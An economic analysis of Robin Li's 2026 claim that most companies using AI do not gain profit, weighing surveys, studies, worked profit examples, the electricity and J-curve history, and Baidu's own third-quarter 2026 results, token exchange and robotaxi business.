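A factory can run better without earning more, especially in a crowded market. Gan Jie, Li Xuenan and Wang Xiaolong (2026), in *三季度产业经济观察*, report that 92.6 per cent of the firms in the school's third-quarter business survey thought supply exceeded demand in China. In September factory-gate prices were up 5 per cent from a year earlier, while the prices factories paid for their inputs were up 6.9 per cent. A firm that uses AI to save money in such a market may have to spend the saving on more expensive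 materials or pass it on to buyers, so its profit may not rise, though it might have fallen without AI.

State media have been more optimistic. In August, China Daily's *AI adoption powering industrial profit growth* (2026) credited AI with raising manufacturers' profits. Much of the growth in Chinese industrial profits, however, comes from companies that supply AI. Profits at makers of electronic equipment rose 100 per cent in the first three quarters, according to DoNews, and the industry ministry attributed this mainly to strong demand for AI and strong exports. Profits from selling servers don't show whether the buyers will profit too.

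Official statisticians also surveyed 200 manufacturers in Hefei, and Wei Min (2026) reports marked benefits there. Hefei has supported its AI industry unusually heavily, so its factories don't represent the rest of China well. Yao Shujie and Hong Tao (2026), in *人工智能与企业价值链重构的理论机制和实证检验*, found that Chinese companies that use AI move into more valuable work, partly because AI lowers their costs. These findings make higher profits plausible, but moving into more valuable work isn't the outcome Li asked about.

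### Studies that use companies' records

A few studies measure AI's effects without relying on managers' opinions. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, combined a survey of AI use with company accounts. Companies that adopt AI may already have been better run, so the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used US Census records to follow manufacturers that adopted AI between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Lu Fang and colleagues (2025) used the best method, random assignment, on the narrowest subject, a single large online retailer. They gave some customers AI features such as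 a sales chatbot and compared their purchases with those of the other customers.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | More than 12,000 European firms | Output per worker | 4% higher |
| McElheran and colleagues | Tens of thousands of US manufacturers | Productivity soon after adoption | 1.3 percentage points lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces | Pay and hours | Close to zero, with effects above 1% ruled out |
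| Fang and colleagues | Customers of one online retailer | Sales | From no change to 16.3% higher, depending on the feature |

A 4 per cent rise in output per worker could raise profit by more than 4 per cent. Suppose a firm adds $100 million of value to the materials it buys and pays $60 million of that in wages, leaving $40 million for its owners. If the same workers add 4 per cent more value for the same pay, the owners get $44 million, a rise of 10 per cent before the cost of the AI. They get less than this if competition forces prices down or workers win higher wages.

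Only the American study found a clearly negative result, and it covered older technology in factories. McElheran and colleagues found that the losses were temporary for many firms and that early adopters later grew faster. In the Danish study, pay did not change, so employers may have kept the benefit, but it was small because workers saved only about 3 per cent of their working time.

None of these studies measures whether the typical company that uses current AI earns more profit because of it, which is what Li asked about. They also mostly cover the years before agents became common, so their estimates are probably too low for a company that uses agents well in 2026, though nobody has shown by how much.

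### Does "most companies" hold?

McKinsey's finding probably holds for rich Western countries, since more representative surveys had the same result. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) used surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, run by central banks and universities. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent of all firms said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even if every non-user reported no effect, at least 50 of the 70 per cent that used AI must have reported none either, which is over 70 per cent of users.

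No good survey of AI's effect on profit is available for China, the country Li knows best. The business school's results cover only industry and concern operations in general. "Improved operations" almost certainly didn't mean higher profit for every Chinese factory that uses AI, and the share for which it did is unknown. If the two were the same, Li would be plainly wrong about these factories.

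Li's claim is well supported as a description of what managers report internationally, especially if he meant significant gains. It is much weaker as a claim about AI's actual effect on profits, because managers can miss small gains and can't see losses that AI may have prevented.

### How a faster worker can leave profit unchanged

A study of customer support shows how McKinsey's two main figures, 80 per cent and 37 per cent, can both be accurate. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant read the workers' text chats with customers and suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant to different workers at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

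Workers using the assistant solved 15 per cent more customer problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved by about 30 per cent, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their answers fell a little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it gave beginners methods that would otherwise have taken them months to learn.

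The study did not measure the company's profit. A hypothetical company can show how a 15 per cent gain might affect it. The company has revenue of $100 million and an operating profit of $10 million. Each year it spends $4 million on 100 support workers, at $40,000 each, and $100,000 on the AI. If the workers become 15 per cent faster, 87 of them can do the work of 100. The effect on profit depends on how the company uses that gain.

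| What happens | Change in yearly profit, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Same staff, same number of customer problems | −$100,000 |
| 13 fewer workers | +$420,000 |
| 15% more problems to solve, no new staff needed | +$500,000 |
| 13 fewer workers, but competition cuts prices by 0.5% | −$80,000 |

In the first row, every worker could truthfully say in a survey that AI had made them more productive, and the company would still be $100,000 worse off. AI does not create more customer problems to solve, so the workers have more spare time. Customers may get quicker answers and stay with the company longer, but that would take a year or more to show in revenue.

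In the third row, the company would otherwise have had to hire 15 people. This is the best case, and growing companies are the most likely to be in it. Even so, profit rises by only 5 per cent, because support is a small part of what the company does. To raise profit by much more, AI would have to speed up many kinds of work at once, and the company might also have to reorganise that work.

The last row shows that a little competition is enough to remove the gain. Cutting prices by half a per cent costs the company $500,000, more than it saved on staff and AI together.

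### Profit from fewer staff

AI could raise profits by replacing workers even if it never adds to sales. A company that gained only in this way would pass Li's test, because he asked whether revenue or profit goes up.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had. Now 39 per cent expect reductions in the coming year. If the same proportion of these expectations comes true, about 17 per cent will report reductions. But models have improved a great deal since 2025, so that proportion may not hold.

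Similarly, Aldasoro and colleagues found no fall in employment at European firms that adopted AI. In the Chinese business school's second-quarter results, 31.9 per cent of firms using AI said it replaced some jobs, while 46.3 per cent said it helped people do their jobs better. Many of the savings from job cuts, if they come, are therefore still ahead. That is a reason for investors to be more hopeful than Li's claim suggests, though the cuts would hurt the workers who lose their jobs.

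Companies can also use AI to spend less on software. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because its own staff could build it with coding agents. This raises the customer's profit, as Li wants. But the software seller, which is often in the application layer, loses a sale, while the maker of the coding agent gains revenue. Customers could therefore profit from AI in a way that makes Li's inverted pyramid harder to build.

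## Why gains may wait for changes in how companies work

Li attributes flat profits, despite faster workers, to companies adding AI to their old ways of working. He gave this explanation at Baidu World in Beijing on 12 November 2026, in response to managers who wonder why their token bills rise but their profits do not. "We have only changed the motors and have not redesigned the factory," he said, according to Leidi's *李彦宏：换AI新电机只是起点* (2026).

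In Shenzhen he used the same comparison to answer a question about how small and medium-sized firms could benefit from AI. According to The Paper, he said electricity contributed little to GDP when factories had electric motors but nobody had yet invented the assembly line. Phoenix reported that he also placed organisational ability above his four layers, in effect adding a fifth. If he is right, companies will need more than better models and applications to benefit from AI.

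Li contrasts his "intelligent organisation" with the hierarchies that most companies have now. At a forum during the same conference, Ren Xin, the founder of AI Alchemy (AI炼金术), said the problem with such companies is that employees write documents faster with AI but then sit through the same meetings and wait for the same approvals, according to Qianlong's *AI时代企业组织形态如何变革？* (2026).

Suppose a change to a product passes through five people and takes ten days, with three days spent on work and seven spent waiting for the next person. If AI makes everybody three times as fast, the work takes one day but the change still takes eight, a saving of 20 per cent. If the company also reorganises so that one person does all five jobs with the same AI, the waiting disappears and the change takes one day, a saving of 90 per cent.

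### Li's three principles

Li wants companies to remove the boundaries between jobs and organise work by task instead. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) reports that he expects most jobs to merge into two broad groups, "builders", who create products or services, and "sellers", whose work depends on communication and trust.

Baidu's example is its department for digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters. Each request used to pass between product managers, designers, programmers and testers. With an agent called BiuBiuAgent, one employee can now handle some requests from start to finish. According to the sponsored article on Caixin's website, a new graduate finished a request in one day that would previously have taken five kinds of specialist at least ten days.

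Some boundaries exist for a good reason, however. A separate tester may notice mistakes that a programmer overlooked, and companies stop the person who requests a payment from also approving it. Li's principle needs exceptions for work where one person's role is to check another's.

Much of a company's skill exists only in its employees' heads, and Li wants companies to write it down in a form that colleagues and AI agents can reuse. An experienced auditor, for instance, can tell which risks are serious and when an old case is a useful guide to a new one. Baidu has loaded business records and past cases into a system that helps plan audits and look for problems. Auditors review the results and add their own judgement to the system's rules.

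The customer-support study described earlier is good evidence for this principle, because the AI assistant spread the best workers' methods to beginners. But employees have little reason to record the knowledge that makes them hard to replace unless the company rewards them for doing so. Li also said that competitors cannot copy, poach or buy this kind of organisational ability, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026). That seems too optimistic, since knowledge is usually easier to copy once it is written down.

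Li wants companies to measure the result of each round of work and use it to improve the next, which he sums up as "measurable + looping = continuous evolution".

Baidu used this method to speed up its Ernie 5.5 Flash model. Engineers chose a target, marked which parts of the code the system could change and kept their existing tests. The system then proposed changes, rewrote the code, ran experiments and recorded the results. On one of Baidu's own chips, the best version produced text about 6.2 times as fast as the original and passed every correctness test. The system also recorded a failed change that made the model 14 per cent slower, so that nobody would need to try it again.

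Speed is an ideal target because a computer can measure it within minutes, while a company may not learn for a year whether it hired the right person or entered the right market. A bad measure can also do harm. For example, a support agent that aims for short conversations might end them without helping the customer.

### Baidu's results

Li offered Baidu as an early example of an intelligent organisation. The table gives the main figures, all of which come from Baidu.

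| Measure | Change | What Baidu has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Agents active each day | About 5,000 to 37,000 in a year | What their work is worth |
| Tasks agents complete each week | About 84,000 to more than 1 million in a year | What makes a task "effective" |
| Delivery time in the digital-human department | 28.8% shorter | How comparable teams did |
| Internal audit that AI carries out automatically | 40% | Whether it finds as many problems |
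| Research and development output per employee | 40% higher | How it measures output |

The number of agents has grown, and weekly tasks per daily active agent have risen from about 17 to at least 27. But a company can raise the number of active agents simply by telling its staff to use more of them.

The most impressive stories are not typical. If the digital-human department used to need ten days for a request, a reduction of 28.8 per cent would leave it needing about seven, while the new graduate needed only one. Ziniu News' *如何让AI推进智能组织建设？* (2026) reports that two people in Baidu's self-driving data team finished in a month what would have taken a traditional team of ten about three months. That is 15 times as much work per person per month, whereas the average gain in research and development across Baidu was 40 per cent.

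An admiring column on TMTPost, *李彦宏：不仅是预言家，还是先行者* (2026), adds that output per person in the digital-human department rose 125 per cent. The department completed 564 product updates in the third quarter. If "output" means the number of updates, a team could raise it by making each update smaller.

The biggest weakness of Baidu's figures is that the company has published no control groups. AI models improved greatly over the same year, so a team that kept its old jobs but received the same models might have improved just as much. The figures therefore can't show how much of the gain came from reorganizing work rather than from better models, a distinction Li's argument depends on.

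They also do not show any effect on profit. Baidu's total revenue fell 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and Beijing Business Today's *百度要建AI新工厂* (2026) noted that profit was still under pressure. This does not refute Li, since Baidu might have done worse without the changes, but Baidu has not yet passed the test he set for other companies.

Baidu's recent history also seems at odds with his advice. It has reorganised its AI teams almost continuously since 2023, and the changes have generally returned control of its models to Li, according to EqualOcean's *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* (2026). Changing who reports to whom is different from redesigning how people work, but tighter control by the founder does not make a company less hierarchical.

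The hotel group Haiwaihai used Baidu's technology to build an agent that suggests room prices, using data from its own booking system and the travel site Ctrip. Baidu says room revenue rose 10 per cent at the hotels in the trial, but it gives no comparison with other hotels, so a busy season could explain part of the rise. If the agent did raise revenue, that counts slightly against Li's diagnosis, because the group seems to have improved one existing task without redesigning its organisation.

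### What happened when factories got electricity

Li is right that electricity took a long time to make factories much more productive. The economist He Fan told the Baidu World forum that there was no improvement in the first 30 to 40 years. But the assembly line explains only a small part of the delay.

Warren Devine described the change in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

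Factories changed to electricity in stages:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.
2. They divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off one group without stopping the others.
3. They gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and install overhead cranes where the belts had been.

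Most of the benefit came at the third stage, and even factories that had no use for an assembly line, such as printing works and textile mills, could get it. This strengthens Li's comparison in one respect, because many smaller changes to the order of work could have a similar effect without an invention as dramatic as the assembly line.

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but productivity growth in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the 1920s acceleration.

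His account also shows a weakness in Li's version. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and only a little over half in 1919. Electricity contributed little to GDP at first partly because most factories did not use it. AI's small effect on the economy so far could likewise be due to limited use as well as poor organisation.

A single company could benefit in far less than 40 years. Ford introduced its moving assembly line for car chassis in 1913, and by the following spring it had cut the time to assemble one from about twelve and a half hours to just over an hour and a half. Factories as a whole took decades because they began changing at different times. If Li is right about AI, companies that redesign their work well should see results within a few years, even if the wider economy takes much longer.

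### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a company also costs money before it brings any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this distorts productivity figures. Accountants and government statisticians treat buying a machine as an investment, but they mostly treat paying employees to redesign workflows, train colleagues or organise data as an ordinary cost, even though the results will be useful for years.

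Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year, after the cost of materials, and its wages and other costs are $9 million. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers and redesign the company's work around AI. They then return to their usual jobs, and all 100 employees are 10 per cent more productive.

| Each year | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
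| Employees serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Recorded output | $10m | $9m | $11m |
| Recorded output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Profit | $1m | $0 | $2m |

During the redesign, productivity appears to fall by 10 per cent. If statisticians counted the new workflow as output, valued at the $1 million of production lost each year to create it, measured productivity would not fall. After the redesign, productivity appears to jump by 22 per cent, which overstates the improvement because the figures leave out the two years of investment behind it. On a graph, the fall and later rise look like the letter J.

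The company gives up $2 million of profit and then earns an extra $1 million a year, so it breaks even four years after it began, ignoring interest. In a survey after 18 months, its managers would truthfully report that AI had not raised profit.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to earlier computer hardware and software. They estimated that, with the hidden investment counted, American productivity by the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures. The temporary fall in productivity that McElheran and colleagues found at American manufacturers also fits the J-curve.

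The J-curve gives a different reason for today's weak profits than Li does, although it is often treated as support for arguments like his. Li says that companies gain little because they have not reorganised, while the J-curve explanation is that they are spending money on reorganising now. If Li is right, the companies making the biggest changes should already be doing better than the rest, whereas the J-curve implies that they should be doing worse for the moment.

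Yang Yuanqing, the head of the computer maker Lenovo, gave advice at Baidu World that fits the J-curve better. He said companies should start exploring early and use plenty of tokens, because that is the only way to find where the productivity gains are. On that view, some of the token bills that trouble managers are an investment in finding out what works. But a company wasting money looks the same at this stage, so a fall in profit is not evidence that a rise will follow.

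### Do companies that reorganise gain more?

Few companies have reorganised as thoroughly as Li recommends. In a Deloitte survey reported in the DoNews column *智能组织，正在成为企业的必答题* (2026), only 15 per cent of organisations were using groups of agents at scale across several departments. However, 74 per cent of managers expected to redesign or build nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years. DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事* reports that Microsoft found employees were adopting AI while workflows and ways of judging performance stayed the same. These findings support Li's description of companies, but they do not show that the 15 per cent earn more than the rest.

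In an early 2025 survey, McKinsey compared 25 features of organisations that used generative AI and found that redesigning workflows had the strongest link with an effect on operating profit. In another survey later that year, it found that the organisations gaining most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned workflows.

Those results are what Li would predict, but they do not show that redesign caused the profits. Well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at profiting from AI, and a company already making money from AI can more easily afford to reorganise. Both surveys also relied on managers' own estimates of profit, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

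An experiment with start-ups provides better evidence. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Rembrand Koning and a colleague studied 515 young companies and showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The companies in that group found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others, and their revenue was about 1.9 times as high. Random selection should have spread the better-run companies evenly between the groups.

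This is the strongest support for Li's remedy, but start-ups are unlike most of the companies he has in mind. They have few old workflows to replace and few managers to persuade, and their revenue is much easier to double because it starts small. A bank with 50,000 employees could not expect similar gains.

Large companies do provide some evidence for the first principle. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed ideas for new products alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. AI can therefore help people work outside their own speciality, as Li says. However, the experiment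 measured only the quality of proposals, not whether the company could turn them into products that sell.

Research on computers suggests how long the gains from AI might take. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. The gains linked to computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed to the time it takes to reorganise a company. The gains from electricity took much longer, but five to seven years is still a long wait for anyone who has to pay for AI chips.

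Together, these studies make it likely that reorganising helps, at least in companies that do it well. They do not show that poor organisation is the main reason for today's weak profits. Competition may instead be passing the gains to customers, as in the delivery example, and a redesign would not prevent that once every company had copied it.

### How long is too long?

Li's explanation is hard to refute while profits are weak. If a company uses AI and gains nothing, he can reply that it has not reorganised enough, and he has not said how much would be enough or how long it should take. To test the explanation fairly, researchers could identify companies that follow his three principles before any results are known, then compare their profits a few years later with those of similar companies that don't. If the first group did no better, his diagnosis would be wrong.

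The electricity comparison may also exaggerate the delay. A factory owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to keep both until they wore out, but an office can change its workflow without rebuilding. Unlike motors, agents can also adapt to an old organisation by reading the same emails and using the same software as the staff. As models improve, they may depend less on companies being redesigned, and they can do some of the redesigning themselves, such as writing down unrecorded procedures.

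But people can be harder to change than buildings. Ren argues that AI competes with the traditional organisation because it can collect information, hand out tasks and check on progress, which is much of what middle managers do. He suggests that instead of simply dismissing these managers, companies should have them concentrate on setting goals, judging risks and taking responsibility for decisions. However, the managers who would have to carry out this change often have the most to lose from it.

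The length of the delay is crucial for investors, as the data-centre example showed. If AI takes as long as computers did to produce most of its gains, many of the chips companies bought in 2026 will be obsolete by then. Generators and power lines lasted much longer than chips do, and electricity companies could sell power for lighting and trams while factories slowly changed.

AI suppliers also have customers who don't need to reorganise, such as chatbot subscribers and programmers who use coding agents. Their payments will cover part of the cost of waiting for other companies to reorganise, but may not cover enough. The more those companies have to change before they profit from AI, the greater the risk to whoever paid for the first chips.

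## How Baidu's own business bears on the warning

Baidu is among the companies buying AI chips before most customers have learned to profit from them. Baidu (2026) published its third-quarter results on 16 November, the day before Li's warning. Its cloud revenue had nearly doubled in a year, but its AI applications had not grown and its operating profit had fallen.

### Where the growth came from

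Baidu's total revenue for the three months to the end of September was 30.8 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion), 1 per cent less than a year earlier. Revenue from online marketing, which is mostly search advertising, fell by 3.4 billion yuan, or 22 per cent, to 11.9 billion yuan. Growth in cloud revenue roughly offset that decline.

Baidu divides its AI revenue into three lines. AI cloud infrastructure includes renting out GPUs, supplying Baidu's own Kunlun chips and selling access to models. AI applications include an online document library, cloud storage and an office agent. AI-native marketing is advertising that uses agents and digital humans. The 2026 figures below, in billions of yuan, are from Beijing Business Today's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026), and the 2025 figures are from Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*.

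| AI revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +4.0 |
| Applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 9.6 | 13.2 | +3.6 |

All of the growth in Baidu's AI business came from infrastructure, while the rest of the business shrank. Revenue from GPU cloud, the fastest-growing large part, rose 191 per cent. Li wants an industry in which applications are worth far more than the layers beneath them, but Baidu's revenue is shifting towards infrastructure. Baidu earned 1.6 times as much from infrastructure as from applications in 2025 and 3.2 times as much in 2026.

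Li has said repeatedly that applications will be more profitable in the long run than selling computing power or tokens, according to Kuaima Caimei's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Software can indeed earn more profit per yuan of revenue than renting out chips. But Baidu does not publish the profit of either business, and a profitable business that doesn't grow cannot pay for much new equipment.

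Baidu's applications also illustrate his complaint about customers. In September, the share of daily users of its document library and cloud storage who used the AI features was 60.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, but revenue from applications was flat.

Search is an even clearer case, because when Baidu's AI answers a question at the top of the page, the user has less reason to click on an advertisement below. Guangzhou Daily's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%* (2026) reports that Baidu gave this as one reason for the fall in AI-native marketing, saying it had put users' experience ahead of short-term income, and that it also blamed the economy and competition. So one of Baidu's most widely used applications of AI probably benefits its users and reduces its revenue. Kuaima Caimei reports that the Baidu app has also lost users, falling from 655 million a month in the first quarter to 604 million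 in September, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had reached 419 million.

### Six falls in revenue, and several versions of profit

Phoenix's *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026) described the results as the sixth consecutive quarterly fall in revenue, although other reports said Baidu had returned to growth in the first quarter of 2026. Both are probably right. Total revenue began to fall year on year in the second quarter of 2025, which makes the latest fall the sixth. The first-quarter growth was most likely in Baidu's revenue without iQiyi, the video streaming service it controls. By that measure, Baidu also returned to growth in the third quarter, growing 1 per cent, but a 10 per cent fall in iQiyi's revenue pulled the total down.

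Profit is harder to interpret, because Baidu's net income either recovered strongly or fell by more than a third, depending on which figures are used. The figures are in billions of yuan.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income under accounting rules | −11.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted net income | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted operating profit without iQiyi | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

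Baidu's loss in 2025 came from an impairment of 16.2 billion yuan, a reduction in the recorded value of equipment and other long-lived assets. Adjusted net income, which excludes that charge, share-based pay and changes in the value of investments, fell 36 per cent over the year. Operating profit without iQiyi, the best guide to the main business, fell 24 per cent over the year and 56 per cent in a single quarter.

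When Baidu recorded the impairment, it said some of its equipment no longer met current standards of computing efficiency. By the time Li gave his warning, Baidu had already experienced this danger, which faces anyone who buys chips before customers are ready. The write-down also reduces depreciation in later years, so Baidu's cloud business would look more profitable in 2026 even if customers paid the same. Baidu has not said how much of the improvement comes from this.

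### From advertising to computing power

Baidu's margins and cash flow reflect the shift to expensive equipment that Li mentioned in Shenzhen. To rent out more computing power, Baidu has to buy more chips, find buildings for them and pay for electricity. Search advertising also needs servers, but once they are running, showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing. Kuaima Caimei puts the gross margin on Baidu's search advertising at over 70 per cent.

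Excluding iQiyi, Baidu's gross margin fell from 47.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 39.4 per cent a year later, according to Phoenix. Its gross profit fell by about 1.8 billion yuan, although revenue rose slightly. If the lost advertising revenue had a gross margin of 70 per cent, losing it reduced gross profit by about 2.4 billion yuan. Everything else, including 4.0 billion yuan of new cloud revenue, would then have added only about 0.6 billion. That suggests a margin of about 15 per cent on the new cloud revenue, but the actual margin is probably higher because Baidu also spent more on attracting traffic.

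The cash figures are worse. Baidu's operations, again excluding iQiyi, generated 2.6 billion yuan in cash in the quarter, while its capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier to 7.3 billion. That left a shortfall of 4.7 billion yuan, after one of 8.3 billion in the second quarter. Phoenix calculates that Baidu's bank loans rose from about 25.8 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to about 51 billion in September. The recorded value of its leased premises and equipment rose by 16 billion yuan.

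Baidu can easily afford this for some time, since it has 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments. Investors seem to doubt that it will spend the money well. At the closing price on the day of Li's speech, the company was worth about HK$194 billion, or less than 180 billion yuan, which is well below the value of its cash and investments even after subtracting its bank loans.

Selling and administrative expenses also rose 19 per cent from the second quarter, mainly because Baidu set aside more for bills that customers may not pay. It did not say which customers. If they were buying computing power, the provision would be an early sign of the problem Li described, but they could equally be advertisers in a weak economy.

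### What Li told investors about the cloud

The evening before his speech in Shenzhen, Li was much more cheerful about the lower layers. He told investors that the payback period for AI cloud infrastructure was getting shorter, making the business healthier and more sustainable, Cailian Press reported. STAR Market Daily's *百度Q3电话会* (2026) reports that the business's profit and profit margin both rose over the quarter and the year.

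The payback period is the time equipment takes to earn back its purchase price. Suppose a group of chips costs 100 million yuan and would earn 50 million a year, after running costs, if customers rented all of it. With 60 per cent rented, it would earn 30 million a year and pay for itself in 3.3 years, compared with 2.5 years at 80 per cent. Baidu did not disclose its own payback period, so investors can't compare it with the useful life of a chip.

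Some of the improvement may also be hard to repeat. Managers said the cloud was growing mainly because Baidu was using more of the computing power it already had, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. That can continue only until the existing chips are fully used. Baidu expects cloud revenue to keep growing by more than 80 per cent a year for the next few quarters, and plans to speed up new investment in 2027, within limits set by customers' demand and how long it takes to recover the money. Growth of 80 per cent would take quarterly cloud revenue from 8.2 billion yuan to nearly 15 billion in a year, and much of the increase would have to come from chips that Baidu has not yet bought.

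Long contracts make such purchases safer. According to the sponsored article on Caixin's website, Baidu's three largest GPU cloud customers by contract value all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, and one new contract was six times as long as the old one. Goldman Sachs found that more customers were also paying in advance. Shen Dou, who runs the cloud business, said some companies had moved AI from experiments into their core operations and now needed computing power constantly.

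Customers' multi-year contracts with Baidu are evidence against Li's warning, because a company that expects to give up AI would be unlikely to sign one. The evidence is weaker if the customers are AI start-ups spending their investors' money, and Baidu did not identify them. Fixed contracts protect Baidu well if rents fall for a year or two, but much less if customers never earn enough from AI, because those customers could go bankrupt and stop paying.

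Li's two messages are compatible, because on Monday he described what customers had agreed to pay and on Tuesday he asked whether they would gain enough to keep paying. But investors who heard only Monday's remarks would have had little idea that he considered Tuesday's question urgent.

### The Token Exchange

The Token Exchange (词元所), which Li launched at Baidu World on 12 November, earns money from other companies' models. Model developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Baidu itself, sell on it, as do independent companies that run models on their own computers. The buyers are businesses, software developers and individuals, who can compare prices and performance, then switch between suppliers through a single API.

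Buyers had trouble knowing what they were getting. Many resellers offer access to the same model at different prices, and Li said they take no responsibility for its quality, speed or reliability. Some may not supply the model they advertise. A dishonest reseller could charge for a large model, send the customer's questions to a cheaper one and keep the difference, and the customer might notice only slightly worse answers.

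Baidu tests each model before listing it. It compares the model's "fingerprint" (characteristic patterns in its output) with the genuine model's, and measures its ability, speed and availability. Baidu then keeps monitoring the service and gives each supplier a public credit rating. Yang (2026), in *百度世界大会2026*, reports that the ratings also cover security and whether a supplier honours its contracts.

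Price alone can be a poor guide even when every supplier is honest. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the same task to Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash model through different suppliers. One took about 9 minutes and charged $0.48, while another took about 49 minutes and charged $0.41. The slower service might suit an overnight job but would be useless to a customer-service department.

Yicai reported that after a month of trials, the exchange had more than 100 sources of supply and was handling over 700 billion tokens a day. More than 1,000 customers joined on the first day after the launch, according to company-supplied text in Caijing. The exchange is still tiny for Baidu. If buyers paid an average of 50 cents per million tokens and Baidu kept 5 per cent, it would earn about $6 million a year, compared with total revenue of about $4.3 billion a quarter.

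Baidu sells its own Ernie models on the exchange and rates the suppliers that compete with them, though Li calls the exchange neutral and compares it to a stock exchange. Stock exchanges sometimes list their own shares too, but a regulator oversees them when they do. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told China Business Herald that it was still unclear whether the platform could be fair.

The exchange could help customers profit from AI by making tokens cheaper and more reliable. It would do little for a company that has a good, cheap model but no useful work for it, which is the problem Li stressed in Shenzhen. The exchange also gives Baidu a way to earn from tokens without having the best model, a sensible precaution when some investors think Ernie has fallen behind.

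### Robotaxis as the perfect example

Li's favourite application, the driverless taxi, has grown quickly. Apollo Go provided 3.1 million rides in the third quarter of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and had passed 17 million in total by that November, according to TechNode's *Baidu Q3 adjusted net profit declines while AI revenue grows over 50%* (2025). Growth since then is hard to judge because reports of the 2026 results give distances instead of rides. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026) reports that the cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total by the end of October.

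Growth was fast in some cities. Orders for driverless cars rose about 170 per cent in Shenzhen in one quarter, and Baidu doubled its fleet in Dubai.

Apollo Go remains a small business, and Baidu's revenue breakdown does not list it separately. At 3 yuan per kilometre, roughly an ordinary Chinese taxi fare, those 34 million kilometres would have earned about 100 million yuan, or 0.3 per cent of Baidu's revenue. Baidu said in 2025 that its cars in Wuhan were covering their own costs, but such calculations usually leave out the years of research behind the cars. The service might become very profitable when it is larger, but in 2026 it captured little of the value it created.

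Li's claim that the taxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers repeats one Baidu made in May 2024 about driving software it was launching. That year Baidu also said its taxis' rate of insurance claims was one-fourteenth that of human drivers. Li did not say whether his ratio is based on such figures. Insurance claims are an imperfect measure of safety, because robotaxis may drive more slowly and on easier streets than the average car, and the owner of a large fleet may repair small dents without filing a claim.

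Li introduced the claim by talking about road deaths, but Apollo Go has not driven far enough to prove his ratio for deaths. American drivers have roughly 0.75 deaths per 100 million kilometres. Over Apollo Go's 390 million kilometres, that rate would produce about three deaths, and a fleet ten times as safe would have about 0.3. Even a record of no deaths would not prove the ratio, because a fleet only twice as safe as human drivers would have nearly a one-in-four chance of the same result. To establish a tenfold difference with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive about 4 billion kilometres without a death, which would take more than 25 years at the third quarter's pace.

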